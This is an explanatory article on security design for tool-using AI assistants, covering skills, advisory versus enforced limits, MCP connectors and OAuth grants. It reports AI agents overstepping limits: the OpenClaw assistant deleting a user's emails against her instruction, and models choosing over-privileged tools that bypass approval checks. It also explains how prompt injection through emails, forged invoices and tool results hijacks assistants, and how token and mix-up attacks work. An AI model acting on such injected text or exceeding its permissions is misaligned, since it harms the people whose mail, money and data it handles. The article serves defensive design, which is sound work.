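# Permission and security design for AI assistants that use external tools and data

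## How an assistant reads text and calls tools

A tool-using AI assistant combines a large language model, which reads and generates text, with software that can act on other systems. It can search a mailbox, edit files, run code or pay a bill. The host, also called a harness, is the program around the model. It assembles the model's input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Connectors link the host to outside services such as mail or accounting. Each connector supplies tools, which are the individual operations that the model can call.

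Written procedures describe how the assistant should do a task. A common form is the skill, a folder of instructions that the host loads when a task needs it. Connectors and permissions determine what the assistant can reach and change. People often mistake a procedure for a permission, which leads to many security failures. For example, a procedure might say "never pay more than €5,000 without asking", while the accounting connector accepts payments of any size. That rule is an advisory limit, because the model will usually follow it but may one day break it. A cap inside the accounting system is an enforced limit, because the software rejects a larger payment whatever the model writes.

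### The invoice assistant

In one example, a bookkeeper at a small firm has an assistant that handles supplier invoices. The firm has written a skill for finding new invoices in the mail, filing a copy, comparing each one with the supplier's record, creating the payment and writing to the supplier if something does not match. Three connectors give the assistant six tools.

| Tool | Connector | What it does | Reads or changes |
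|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Mail | Searches the mailbox and opens messages and attachments | Reads |
| Send mail | Mail | Sends a message to any address | Changes |
| Read file | File store | Opens a stored document | Reads |
| Save file | File store | Creates or overwrites a document | Changes |
| Look up records | Accounting | Shows suppliers, bank details and past bills | Reads |
| Create payment | Accounting | Pays an amount to a bank account | Changes |

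Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its developer documentation for Claude, similarly distinguishes fetching data from actions with side effects, such as sending an email or updating a record. The last column, however, covers only a tool's direct effect. "Read mail" changes nothing in the mailbox, but it adds whatever other people have written there to the model's input, and anyone who knows the firm's address can send it an invoice. This requires no password and no carelessness by the bookkeeper. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, make this point with a hijacked mail assistant, where fetching the mail and asking for a summary are both routine steps.

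### The tool-call loop

The bookkeeper types "process this morning's invoices". The host and the model then go through a cycle:

1. The host builds the context, which is all the text the model reads at one moment. It contains the general instructions, the definitions of the six tools, the invoice skill once the host has loaded it, and the bookkeeper's request.
2. The model generates a response. This is either a message for the bookkeeper or a tool call, a structured request such as "read mail, received since yesterday, with attachments".
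3. The host checks the tool call against its permission rules. It runs the call, asks a person, or refuses.
4. The host adds the result to the context: the text of the emails, or an error message.
5. The host sends the enlarged context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

In Anthropic's words, "the model never runs anything on its own." It requests an action by writing a tool call, which is text in an agreed form. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the parts of a call as an identifier, the name of the tool, and the input values. The host extracts the name and values, runs the matching code, and returns the output under the same identifier. Ordinary software can therefore always intervene between the model's request and the action.

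Nothing requires that software to do so. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven hosts, most of them for coding, and finds variations of this loop in all of them. The hosts differ widely in what they do at the third step. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about 100 lines, only limits cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex combines written rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which is a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. An assistant can therefore work well, and score well on benchmarks, with almost no permission checks.

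Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and a few other tools on its own servers and feeds their output to the model there. The operation has normally finished by the time the host receives the response, so the host can't inspect each call before it runs. The host's maker can still choose whether to enable such a tool.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding assistant, notes that the model could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers a single request. Each time Codex queries the model, it sends the whole history again, with the newest result at the end. An email that the invoice assistant opened at the second step is thus still part of the model's input at the thirtieth, when the model may be filling in a payment. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version only when it approaches the maximum length the model can take in.

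Refusing a tool call doesn't necessarily stop the model from proposing more. The host can return the refusal as an error, which the model reads like any other result. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections. After a refusal, a model may similarly propose a different call that has the same effect, and a rule that blocks only the first call won't prevent this.

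### One stream of text

Developers see the context as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "tool", but the messages are joined into one continuous string for the model. OpenAI has published the format that its open gpt-oss models use. In its example about the weather in San Francisco, the string contains the general settings, the developer's instructions and tool definitions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its tool call, and the returned weather report, in that order. Special markers show where each message begins and which role it has. Software then converts the whole string, including the markers, into a single sequence of tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a piece of text.

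In the invoice assistant's context, a sentence from the firm's skill ("pay the amount shown to the account on the invoice") and a sentence from a supplier's email ("please note our new account number") reach the model in the same form. The markers record that one came from the firm and the other from a tool, but they do not ensure that the model treats the first as an order and the second only as information. A simple rule against acting on tool results would not help much here, because an invoice is a request for money and the assistant has to take the amount and the account from it to pay it.

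Older technologies had the same weakness, and engineers removed it by separating the two kinds of content. The telephone network once carried commands and voices on one channel, so a caller could whistle a command into the receiver. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), this stopped working after a new signalling system, standard from the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, into a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the typed text separately, so the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction.

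Language models have no separate slot for data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever close this gap as fully as parameterised queries closed the one in databases. The gap allows prompt injection, where text from an untrusted source makes the model do something its user did not ask for.

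Role markers have some effect because developers train models to respect them. OpenAI's format ranks the roles, with the system's text at the top and tool results at the bottom, and the gpt-oss models are supposed to follow the higher role when instructions conflict. Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions inside tool results. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how far such training affects the internal processing of four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical web text under each role marker, so that the classifiers would learn differences caused by the marker and not by writing style.

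They then put real users' messages from 200 conversations under the marker for tool results. The classifiers still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. The measure also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant upload a private file, the hidden command succeeded 2% of the time when it was rated least likely to be user text and 70% when it was rated most likely. The classifier results come from four mid-sized open models, and larger ones may distinguish roles better. But they suggest that models treat a marker as one of several clues to who is speaking, and that an attacker controls some of the others.

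### Whose text, whose powers

Five parties influence what the invoice assistant does. The user is the bookkeeper, who makes requests and answers the host's questions. The organisation is the firm, which owns the mailbox and the money, writes the skill, and can set limits that the bookkeeper may not lift. The host maker supplies the loop and the permission rules, and is often the company that trained the model. A connector maker supplies the code that talks to a service and the descriptions of its tools. The outside author, who has no authority over the assistant, is anyone whose words the assistant reads, such as a supplier, the owner of a web page, or a stranger with the firm's email address.

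The maker of a connector writes part of the assistant's most trusted instructions, though the firm may know little about that company. Each tool's definition includes a plain-language description, and Anthropic's *Define tools* says that the company's servers combine the definitions with the developer's own instructions into a single system prompt, the text that normally carries the most weight. The connector's maker may also be solely responsible for what its tools do. Codex applies its sandbox to its own command-line tool, but Bolin says that tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails."

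The roles in the message format do not correspond to these parties. In Anthropic's interface, the host returns a tool result in a message with the role "user", so a stranger's invoice has the same role as the bookkeeper's request, though it is in a different type of block. Codex also uses the user role for instructions it gathers from several sources and for a description of the folder it is working in. The role alone therefore doesn't identify who wrote a given sentence in the context, and finding out requires tracing how the sentence got there.

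Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes a hostile user, who tries to talk the assistant out of its rules, from a trusted user whose assistant reads hostile content. The bookkeeper is a trusted user who wants the same thing as the firm, and the danger comes from text she may never see.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Security principles for programs that act on someone's behalf long predate language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the rule of least privilege, which says that a program or user should have only the powers the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The paper gives the example of an airline's computer system. A reservation agent can make or cancel a booking for a passenger whose name he can supply. Only a boarding agent can print the full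 passenger list, and only for his own flights. If the police ask the reservation agent for a list, he cannot provide it, and the request goes to the right level of management.

By that standard, the invoice assistant often has more access than it needs. When the bookkeeper asks which bills are due this week, the task requires only the accounting records and perhaps the mail. But the payment tool is also in the assistant's context, so it could create a payment with a single call.

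Saltzer and Schroeder also asked that a system check every access for authority, and they saw that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A host can check every tool call, but the call doesn't show whose words led to it. A payment request looks the same whether it came from the bookkeeper's instruction or from a sentence in a stranger's attachment.

Hardy's short 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a program that has legitimate powers and is made to use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. A computing company let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to the company's system folder so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write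 in that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the bills. The compiler had powers from both the company and the user, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

Hardy's remedy was to have the user hand the compiler a kind of key that both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it. A user without a key to the billing file could not direct output there. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he sees no equivalent repair for them, only ways to reduce the risk and the harm. He recommends that designers put most of their effort into conventional software that constrains what the system can do, and that they treat the worst case as an attacker with direct access to the tools. With the invoice assistant's tools, an attacker could read the firm's mail and files, write to its suppliers in its name, and make payments to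 himself.

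## Written procedures: system prompts, instruction files and skills

Written procedures provide much of what the invoice assistant needs to work for a particular firm. The model learned in training what an invoice is, but not where this firm files its copies, which discrepancies matter, or when the bookkeeper wants to be asked. A system prompt, an instruction file or a skill can supply these details.

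### The Agent Skills format

Agent Skills is an open format for skills that several AI tools can read. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The file begins with a block of settings, known as the frontmatter, and continues with the instructions. The frontmatter has six possible fields:

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | Up to 64 characters, the same as the folder's name |
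| description | Yes | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
| license | No | The licence for the skill |
| compatibility | No | Up to 500 characters on what the skill needs, such as a certain product or network access |
| metadata | No | Any other labels, such as an author or version number |
| allowed-tools | No | Tools that the skill may use without further approval (experimental) |

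Skills have no field for an account, a password or a spending limit. A skill can mention network access under "compatibility", but only as a requirement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, accepts that field but ignores it.

The instructions can take any form, but the specification suggests including steps, examples and common edge cases. Three optional subfolders hold scripts (programs the assistant can run), reference documents, and assets such as templates.

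A host loads all this in three stages, so that skills take up little of the context until a task needs them:

1. At startup, the host loads the name and description of every skill, about 100 tokens for each.
2. When the user or the model activates a skill, the host loads the full body of SKILL.md. The specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens and 500 lines.
3. The assistant opens the other files only when a step calls for them.

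A firm with 40 skills would therefore use about 4,000 tokens at startup, instead of up to 200,000 if the host loaded every body at once. But a rule in the body has no effect until something activates the skill. If the bookkeeper types "pay the Miller bill" and the model calls the payment tool without activating the skill, the firm's payment rules are not in the context. The model chooses skills by their descriptions, which may also be missing from the context. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code limits the list of skills to 1% of the model's context by default. When the list grows too long, Claude Code drops descriptions, starting with those of the least-used skills.

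### A skill for the invoice assistant

The firm's SKILL.md could look like this:

```markdown
---
name: process-invoices
description: Checks, files and pays supplier invoices that arrive
  by mail. Use when the user asks to process or pay invoices or bills.
---

1. Search the mailbox for invoices that arrived since the last run.
2. Save a copy of each one under the supplier's name.
3. Run `scripts/check_totals.py` on the copy to check the arithmetic.
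4. Look up the supplier. Compare the bank account and the order
   number on the invoice with our records.
5. If anything differs, do not pay. Write to the supplier at the
   address in our records, using `assets/query.txt`.
6. If everything matches, pay the amount shown to the account on
   the invoice.

Never pay more than €5,000 without asking the user first.
For foreign currencies, read `references/currency.md`.
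```

This text sets the steps and their order, so filing and checking come before payment. It also adds quality checks. Step 4 would catch many forged invoices, because a forger usually wants the money in a new account. Step 5 uses the address on file because a forged invoice may carry a forged address. The script does the arithmetic the same way every time, but the model still has to run it.

The wording of such steps affects how reliably the model follows them. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises writing instructions concrete enough to verify, so "compare the bank account" is better than "check the invoice carefully". If two instructions conflict, Claude may pick either one. To find out whether a skill helps, Anthropic recommends running a few realistic requests in fresh sessions, with and without the skill, and comparing the results. The firm could use this test to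 estimate how often the assistant checks the bank account, but a good score would not mean that it always will.

The skill doesn't give the assistant access to anything. If the firm disconnects the accounting system, step 6 fails however it is worded. If the firm deletes the skill, the assistant still has the payment tool and can pay bills without any of the checks. The skill's payment rules are only advisory, so they can't guarantee that the assistant will refuse a payment.

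### System prompts, instruction files and chat messages

The host's maker or a developer usually writes the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. A Claude Code user can add to it but must do so again at each launch. An instruction file holds standing rules for a project. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, while other coding assistants use AGENTS.md. Anthropic recommends instruction files for facts that matter in every session, such as naming conventions, and skills for procedures with several steps.

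These texts also differ in what happens to them during compaction, when the host replaces a long conversation with a summary to free up space. In Claude Code they compare as follows:

| Text | When it enters the context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | At the start of each session | Stays in place |
| Instruction file | At the start of each session, as a user message after the system prompt | The host reads the project's main file from disk again |
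| Skill | Name and description at the start, body on activation | The host restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, up to 25,000 in total |
| Instruction typed in the chat | When the user sends it | May be missing from the summary |

A long skill can therefore lose its last lines. The €5,000 rule is near the end of the invoice skill, which is short enough to be kept in full. In an 8,000-token skill, a rule in that position would be lost at the first compaction. Anthropic advises authors to put the most important instructions near the top.

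A company can also install an instruction file that its employees can't switch off. The host then gives the model the text in every session, but the model may still fail to follow it. Anthropic's documentation says there's "no guarantee of strict compliance" with instruction files.

### Advisory and enforced limits

An instruction in a system prompt is advisory even if it says "never", while even a minor setting in the accounting system is enforced. The author's rank and the firmness of the wording don't affect whether a limit is advisory or enforced.

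For companies that use Claude Code, Anthropic says to block tools, commands and files through settings, which the host enforces whatever the model does. The instruction file is for coding style, general behaviour, and reminders about data handling and compliance. A company that has written "do not open customer records" in the instruction file still needs a rule in the settings to block access to those files.

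Anthropic recommends hooks for rules that must hold every time. A hook is a command that the host runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. The firm could write a hook that reads the amount in every payment call and rejects anything above €5,000. This would work even if the model had never seen the rule. The hook would enforce only what its author wrote, so a limit per payment would not prevent two payments of €4,000 each.

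Some safeguards combine enforcement with advisory instructions. Claude Code has a setting that stops the model from starting a skill on its own, which suits a skill that releases new software to customers. If the model tries anyway, the host blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way. That instruction is advisory, because the tools for the individual steps may still be available.

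### The deleted mail

In February 2026, the open-source assistant OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, against her instructions. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can manage mail and calendars. According to her posts on X, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and had added "don't action until I tell you to." The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says her instruction was lost in the process.

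Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders the assistant to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes there. According to a reply on X that PC Gamer reproduced, the single word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort its current task. If so, the software treats that exact word as a command, while other phrasings may only have added messages for the model to read.

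Yue's post reached almost 10 million views, Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone could trust such systems with delegated tasks if Meta's own head of AI safety had trouble with them. But the assistant's permissions mattered more than Yue's expertise. It could delete mail, and the published accounts mention no safeguard except her instruction. No attacker was involved. Yan (2026) concludes from the incident, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

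Yue proposed the compaction explanation herself and was not sure it was complete. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the assistant's files, and thought she might have missed one. In either case, the protection depended on text, and it failed because the host lost one instruction or the model followed another. An enforced limit would have protected the mailbox in both cases. Yue could have connected it without giving the assistant permission to delete, or the host could have required her approval for each deletion.

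Afterwards the assistant apologised and reported that it had saved a new "hard rule" in its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it is still advisory, and the assistant kept the same access to the mailbox.

### Scripts and commands inside a skill

Although the text of a skill grants no access, other parts of the folder, most clearly scripts, can affect what the assistant does. In Claude Code, the host runs a script without loading its code into the context, so the model may receive only the output. The script has whatever powers the host gives it. If the host runs `check_totals.py` as an ordinary program under the bookkeeper's account, the script can open any file that she can open and send data over the internet. It would not use any of the assistant's six tools, so a limit on the payment tool or the mail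 tool would not apply. A permission check would cover only the command that starts the script. The specification calls for clear error messages and a statement of what other software a script needs, but sets no limits on what a script may do.

Claude Code also lets a skill include commands that the host runs and replaces with their output before the model reads the skill. These commands can insert a list of recent changes to a project, for example, but they also mean that activating a skill can run a program. The model cannot stop them from running, because it receives only the output. The host checks the commands against its permission rules first, and a company can switch the feature off for most skills.

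### What "allowed-tools" does

The "allowed-tools" field lists the tools that a skill may use without further approval, although its name suggests that the skill may use no others. The bookkeeper might list only the mail-reading and record-lookup tools, thinking that this prevents the skill from making payments, but the payment tool would remain available under the host's usual rules. If she added the payment tool, the host would stop asking her before each payment.

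According to the specification, the field is experimental and support for it varies between hosts. In Claude Code, the approval lasts until the user's next message, though the skill's text stays in the context after that. A rule that denies a tool or requires the host to ask still overrides the field.

Anthropic warns that a skill can use the field to give itself broad access. Claude Code applies the field even when the skill comes with someone else's project, and in automated runs it does so even in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. It is therefore worth checking the field before the first run, especially since some skills are malicious. A company can also make Claude Code ignore the field in personal and project skills.

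Skills' pre-approval entries vary widely in how much they permit. One sample skill in Anthropic's documentation draws a chart and pre-approves only the script in its own folder. Another, which draws a map of a software project, pre-approves every command that begins with "python3". This covers the skill's own script and any other Python program the model might write or find.

To forbid tools, Claude Code has a separate field called "disallowed-tools", which removes them while the skill is active. This is an enforced limit, but it has several gaps:

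- It ends with the user's next message. If the bookkeeper asks a follow-up question, the removed tools return.
- It isn't part of the Agent Skills standard, so other hosts may not support it. Uploading a skill that contains it to Anthropic's claude.ai fails with an error.
- Claude Code ignores a field name that it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so a spelling mistake leaves the tools available. If the whole settings block contains a formatting error, the skill loads without any of its settings.

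A skill can also contain hooks, which Claude Code keeps active from the moment the skill starts until the session ends. But if the model pays a bill without activating the skill, the skill's hooks won't check the payment. A limit that must always hold is therefore safer in the host's own settings or in the accounting system.

### A written rule for choosing tools, compared with training

A procedure can also apply the principle of least privilege by telling the model to use the least powerful tool that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) studies how often models choose more powerful tools than they need, and whether written instructions or training can change this.

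The 544 scenarios cover eight areas, including databases, health care and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools. Every tool can complete the task, but three have more power than necessary, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip an approval step. Two AI models checked that all the tools were sufficient, and human reviewers discarded unclear cases.

The ordinary tools fail on the first attempt with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and work on the next. None of these errors suggests that the model lacks permission. Each model has five turns, and the study counts a scenario as over-privileged if the model uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to enrol a student in a biology course. The small model Qwen3-4B first tried an ordinary enrolment tool, which was briefly unavailable.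 It then used an administrative tool that forces the enrolment by bypassing the usual checks, although it could have tried again or used either of the other two ordinary tools.

Of the eleven models in the main test, six made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small open models. It was below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, so more capable models may need less correction. Tool errors had a large effect even on the better models. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35. The scoring is strict, because a person who had seen two tools fail might also ask an administrator for help, but retrying either tool would have worked.

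General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. Ministral-8B's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily teach a model to choose the narrower tool for a harmless one, such as enrolling a student.

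The researchers then compared a written instruction with specific training on three small Qwen3 models. In the system prompt, they instructed the models to prefer the least powerful tools, avoid higher permissions unless the task needed them, and retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened once the ordinary tools began to fail.

The training had two stages. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples of careful tool use. They then practised on 1,199 further tasks and received a reward for each attempt:

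| What the model did | Basic reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with ordinary tools only | 1 |
| Tried all the ordinary tools before using a powerful one | 0.3 |
| Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Training reduced over-privileged choices more than the written instruction did. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. After training, the rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before it acts. The models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

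This comparison may favour training somewhat. The practice tasks differed from the test tasks but had the same structure, in which ordinary tools failed once and then worked. The models may partly have learned to try again after an error, which would help less with tools that fail in other ways. The comparison also included only small models, and a larger one might follow the written rule more closely.

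Even after training, Qwen3-8B used more powerful tools than necessary in more than a quarter of the scenarios. It could do so because the host always offered all six tools. If the host had offered only the three ordinary tools, the rate would have been zero for every model, with or without the instruction. A real host would then need a way to provide the more powerful tools for tasks that require them.

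## Connectors and delegated access to accounts

The tools a host can offer depend on its connectors and the accounts people have linked to them. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Claude's directory lists over 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. For each connector, the host creates a client that communicates with exactly one server. The server is the connector maker's program, which supplies the tools and can run on the maker's machines or on the user's computer. The invoice assistant has one client and one server each for mail, files and accounting.

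Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation and passes each server only what it needs, so a mail server cannot directly see the records in an accounting server. But results from both servers enter the same context, so the model can look up a supplier's bank details in one call and put them in an email in the next. Keeping the servers apart doesn't prevent this, so the host needs separate rules for moving data between them.

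### How a host lists and calls tools

To find out what a server offers, the client sends it a "tools/list" request. The server returns a definition of each tool. The mail connector's definition for sending could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "title": "Send mail",
  "description": "Sends a message from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
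      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool in a call, and the title is shown to people. The input schema lists the arguments, their types, and which are required. This schema accepts any text as the recipient. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows a definition to include icons, a schema for the results, and annotations that describe the tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data. Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a careless or dishonest maker could label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

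When the model calls a tool, the client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and arguments. The server must validate the arguments and enforce access controls before it runs the tool. It then returns the result, or an error that the model can use to correct its call.

The specification also allows, but doesn't require, a server to list only the tools that the caller's access permits. If the bookkeeper has granted only read access, the mail connector can leave out "send mail" so that the model never sees it. This would enforce the narrow tool choice that Yang and colleagues tried to teach.

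### One grant, from sign-in to a second request

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The program receives an access token, a string that it sends with each request. The token is limited to certain scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail".

The invoice assistant's grant involves four parties. The bookkeeper owns the mail account. The client requests access to it, and the mail connector's server provides that access. The authorization server signs the bookkeeper in and issues the tokens. It can belong to the connector's maker or to a separate company, such as the one that handles the firm's logins.

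Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the grant proceeds as follows. The scope names are only examples, because each service defines its own.

1. **Discovery.** The client sends the mail server a request without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of a document about itself, preferably with the scope that the request needs, here `mail:read`. The document names the authorization server. The client fetches that server's own description and records its identifier, the issuer.
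2. **Identification.** The client tells the authorization server which program it is. The preferred method for programs with no earlier contact is a web address that leads to a description of the client.
3. **Sign-in and consent.** The client opens the authorization server's page in a browser. Its request contains the scope, the address of the mail server, and a hash, or scrambled form, of a secret that the client has just generated. The bookkeeper signs in and agrees to let the assistant read her mail.
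4. **Token.** The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code. The client checks the issuer, then exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who had intercepted only the code could not exchange it.
5. **Tool call.** The client repeats its request with the token attached, as it will for every later request. The mail server checks that the token is valid, is for this server and covers reading. It then searches the mailbox.
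6. **Step-up.** Some days later an invoice doesn't match the records, and the model calls "send mail". The token doesn't cover this, so the server refuses and names the missing scope, `mail:send`. The client starts a new authorization request for both scopes, receives a new token and tries again.

The client adds the token to each call the model makes, so the token need not enter the model's context. An attacker who hijacks the model therefore doesn't normally get a copy to use elsewhere, but can still use the token by having the model make calls.

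The server's address in the third step binds the token to that one server. Without it, a malicious file connector could present a token it had received to the mail connector. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes this as the most common exploit of its kind in production. For the same reason, a connector must not forward the client's token to another service. If the mail connector is only a layer in front of a mail provider, it needs a separate token issued by the provider.

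Dissanayaka, who designs identity systems at the software company WSO2, also points out that OAuth records consent only once, when the user grants access. The assistant may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. Step-up adds a new decision, but only about the scope. The authorization server receives the client's identity and the scopes requested, but not the email that the model is trying to send. The bookkeeper could therefore approve sending without seeing that the message is addressed to a stranger.

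The connector's maker largely determines how narrow the first grant is. If the server's refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. With a connector that does this, the bookkeeper would be asked to approve sending, and perhaps deleting, messages before the assistant had read any.

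Some hosts have also lacked the sixth step. In February, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the AI code editor Cursor offered no way to approve additional scopes during a session, so users had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. Someone who replied in the forum had trouble finding a connector to test this with, because all those they used granted the account's full permissions. That is one person's experience, but step-up support in a host doesn't help when the connector has only one level of access.

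### What changed in July 2026

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 made six changes to authorization. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that all six apply ideas long established in OAuth and related standards. The three that most directly affect the grant described above are checks on the issuer, rules on the client's own credentials, and the treatment of earlier scopes during step-up.

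The issuer check in the fourth step protects against mix-up attacks. A client with many connectors deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them may try to make the client send him a code that an honest server issued. The secret from the third step doesn't help, because the client sends it along with the code. Under the new rules, the authorization server should include its identifier when it returns the code. The client must compare this identifier with the issuer it recorded during discovery and stop if they differ. Model Context Protocol's (2026) release candidate announcement describes this as a defence that requires little effort against an attack that is more prevalent when one client uses many servers.

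Clients must check the identifier, but sending it is only recommended for authorization servers. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, the proposal behind the change, explains that not every server sends it yet. If the identifier is missing, the client must reject the response if the server has announced that it sends one; otherwise, the client proceeds. The check therefore gives no protection when the honest server doesn't send its identifier. Lauber considered giving each authorization server a different return address instead, but rejected this because a client publishes a fixed description of itself, which can't list every server the client may meet.

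The second change concerns credentials that identify the client program, not the user's token. Some clients register with an authorization server and receive an ID, sometimes with a secret. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to store these under the issuer's identifier and never use them with another authorization server. If the mail connector moves to a new authorization server, the client must register again. Without this rule, a connector could name a malicious authorization server, and the client might send it the old server's credentials. Clients that identify themselves by a web address don't need to register again, because each authorization server looks up the address itself.

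The third change clarifies what happens to earlier scopes during step-up. When a call fails for lack of `mail:send`, the server's refusal may list only that scope. A client that requested only `mail:send` could then receive a token that no longer allowed reading. Clients should now request the new scope together with those they requested before. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by WunderGraph, a company that contributed to this part of the specification, explains that the client does this because only it has a record of the scopes it has accumulated, while the server has the requirements for each operation.

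The step-up process keeps the assistant working, but the assistant's access tends to grow. After the assistant first sends a query to a supplier, its token covers both reading and sending, even if the bookkeeper's next request is only to find last month's invoices. The process doesn't remove a scope when a task ends, so a host that follows least privilege would have to request a narrower token itself or block the sending tool with its own rules.

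### What the specification leaves open

Authorization remains optional in MCP. A remote connector can accept requests from anyone and still comply with the standard, which may be reasonable for a weather service but not for a mailbox. Connectors that communicate with the host as local programs should not use OAuth. They take their credentials from the environment they run in, often a key saved in a settings file. The bookkeeper would see no consent page, and the connector could do whatever the key permits. *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, by SlashID, a company that sells tools for detecting such problems, notes that these connectors never appear in the logs of a firm's identity provider, the service that manages its employees' logins.

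Companies can replace individual consent with an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. An administrator approves a connector once, and employees get access through their existing groups when they first log in. This gives the company central control over connectors and saves employees from clicking through a series of consent pages, but an employee may never have decided whether the assistant should read her mail.

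Centrally controlled access may still be slow to revoke. SlashID found that in the extension's own example, the identity provider issues a grant that expires after 300 seconds, but the client can exchange it for an access token that lasts 24 hours. If the firm withdrew the bookkeeper's access at 14:05, a token issued at 14:02 could work until 14:02 the next day. The identity provider would have a record of approving the token, but not of what the assistant did with it. A firm can choose a shorter period than the 24 hours in the example. The core specification recommends short-lived tokens but sets no maximum.

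### The user's account or a shared one

An assistant can act with the permissions of the person using it, or through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If users share a service account, an accounting system, for example, receives every request from the same account, no matter who is using the assistant. OAuth supports both approaches. With a service account, the client can obtain a token on its own behalf without anyone signing in.

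Suppose the firm has an intern who may look up suppliers but not pay them. If the assistant uses each employee's own grant, the accounting system rejects any payment the intern requests, whatever the model writes. If the assistant uses a shared account that can pay, the accounting system accepts the call, and only the host's or the connector's own rules can stop the payment. The assistant is then a potential confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A forged invoice in the intern's mail could also lead the assistant to request a payment, even if she intends no harm.

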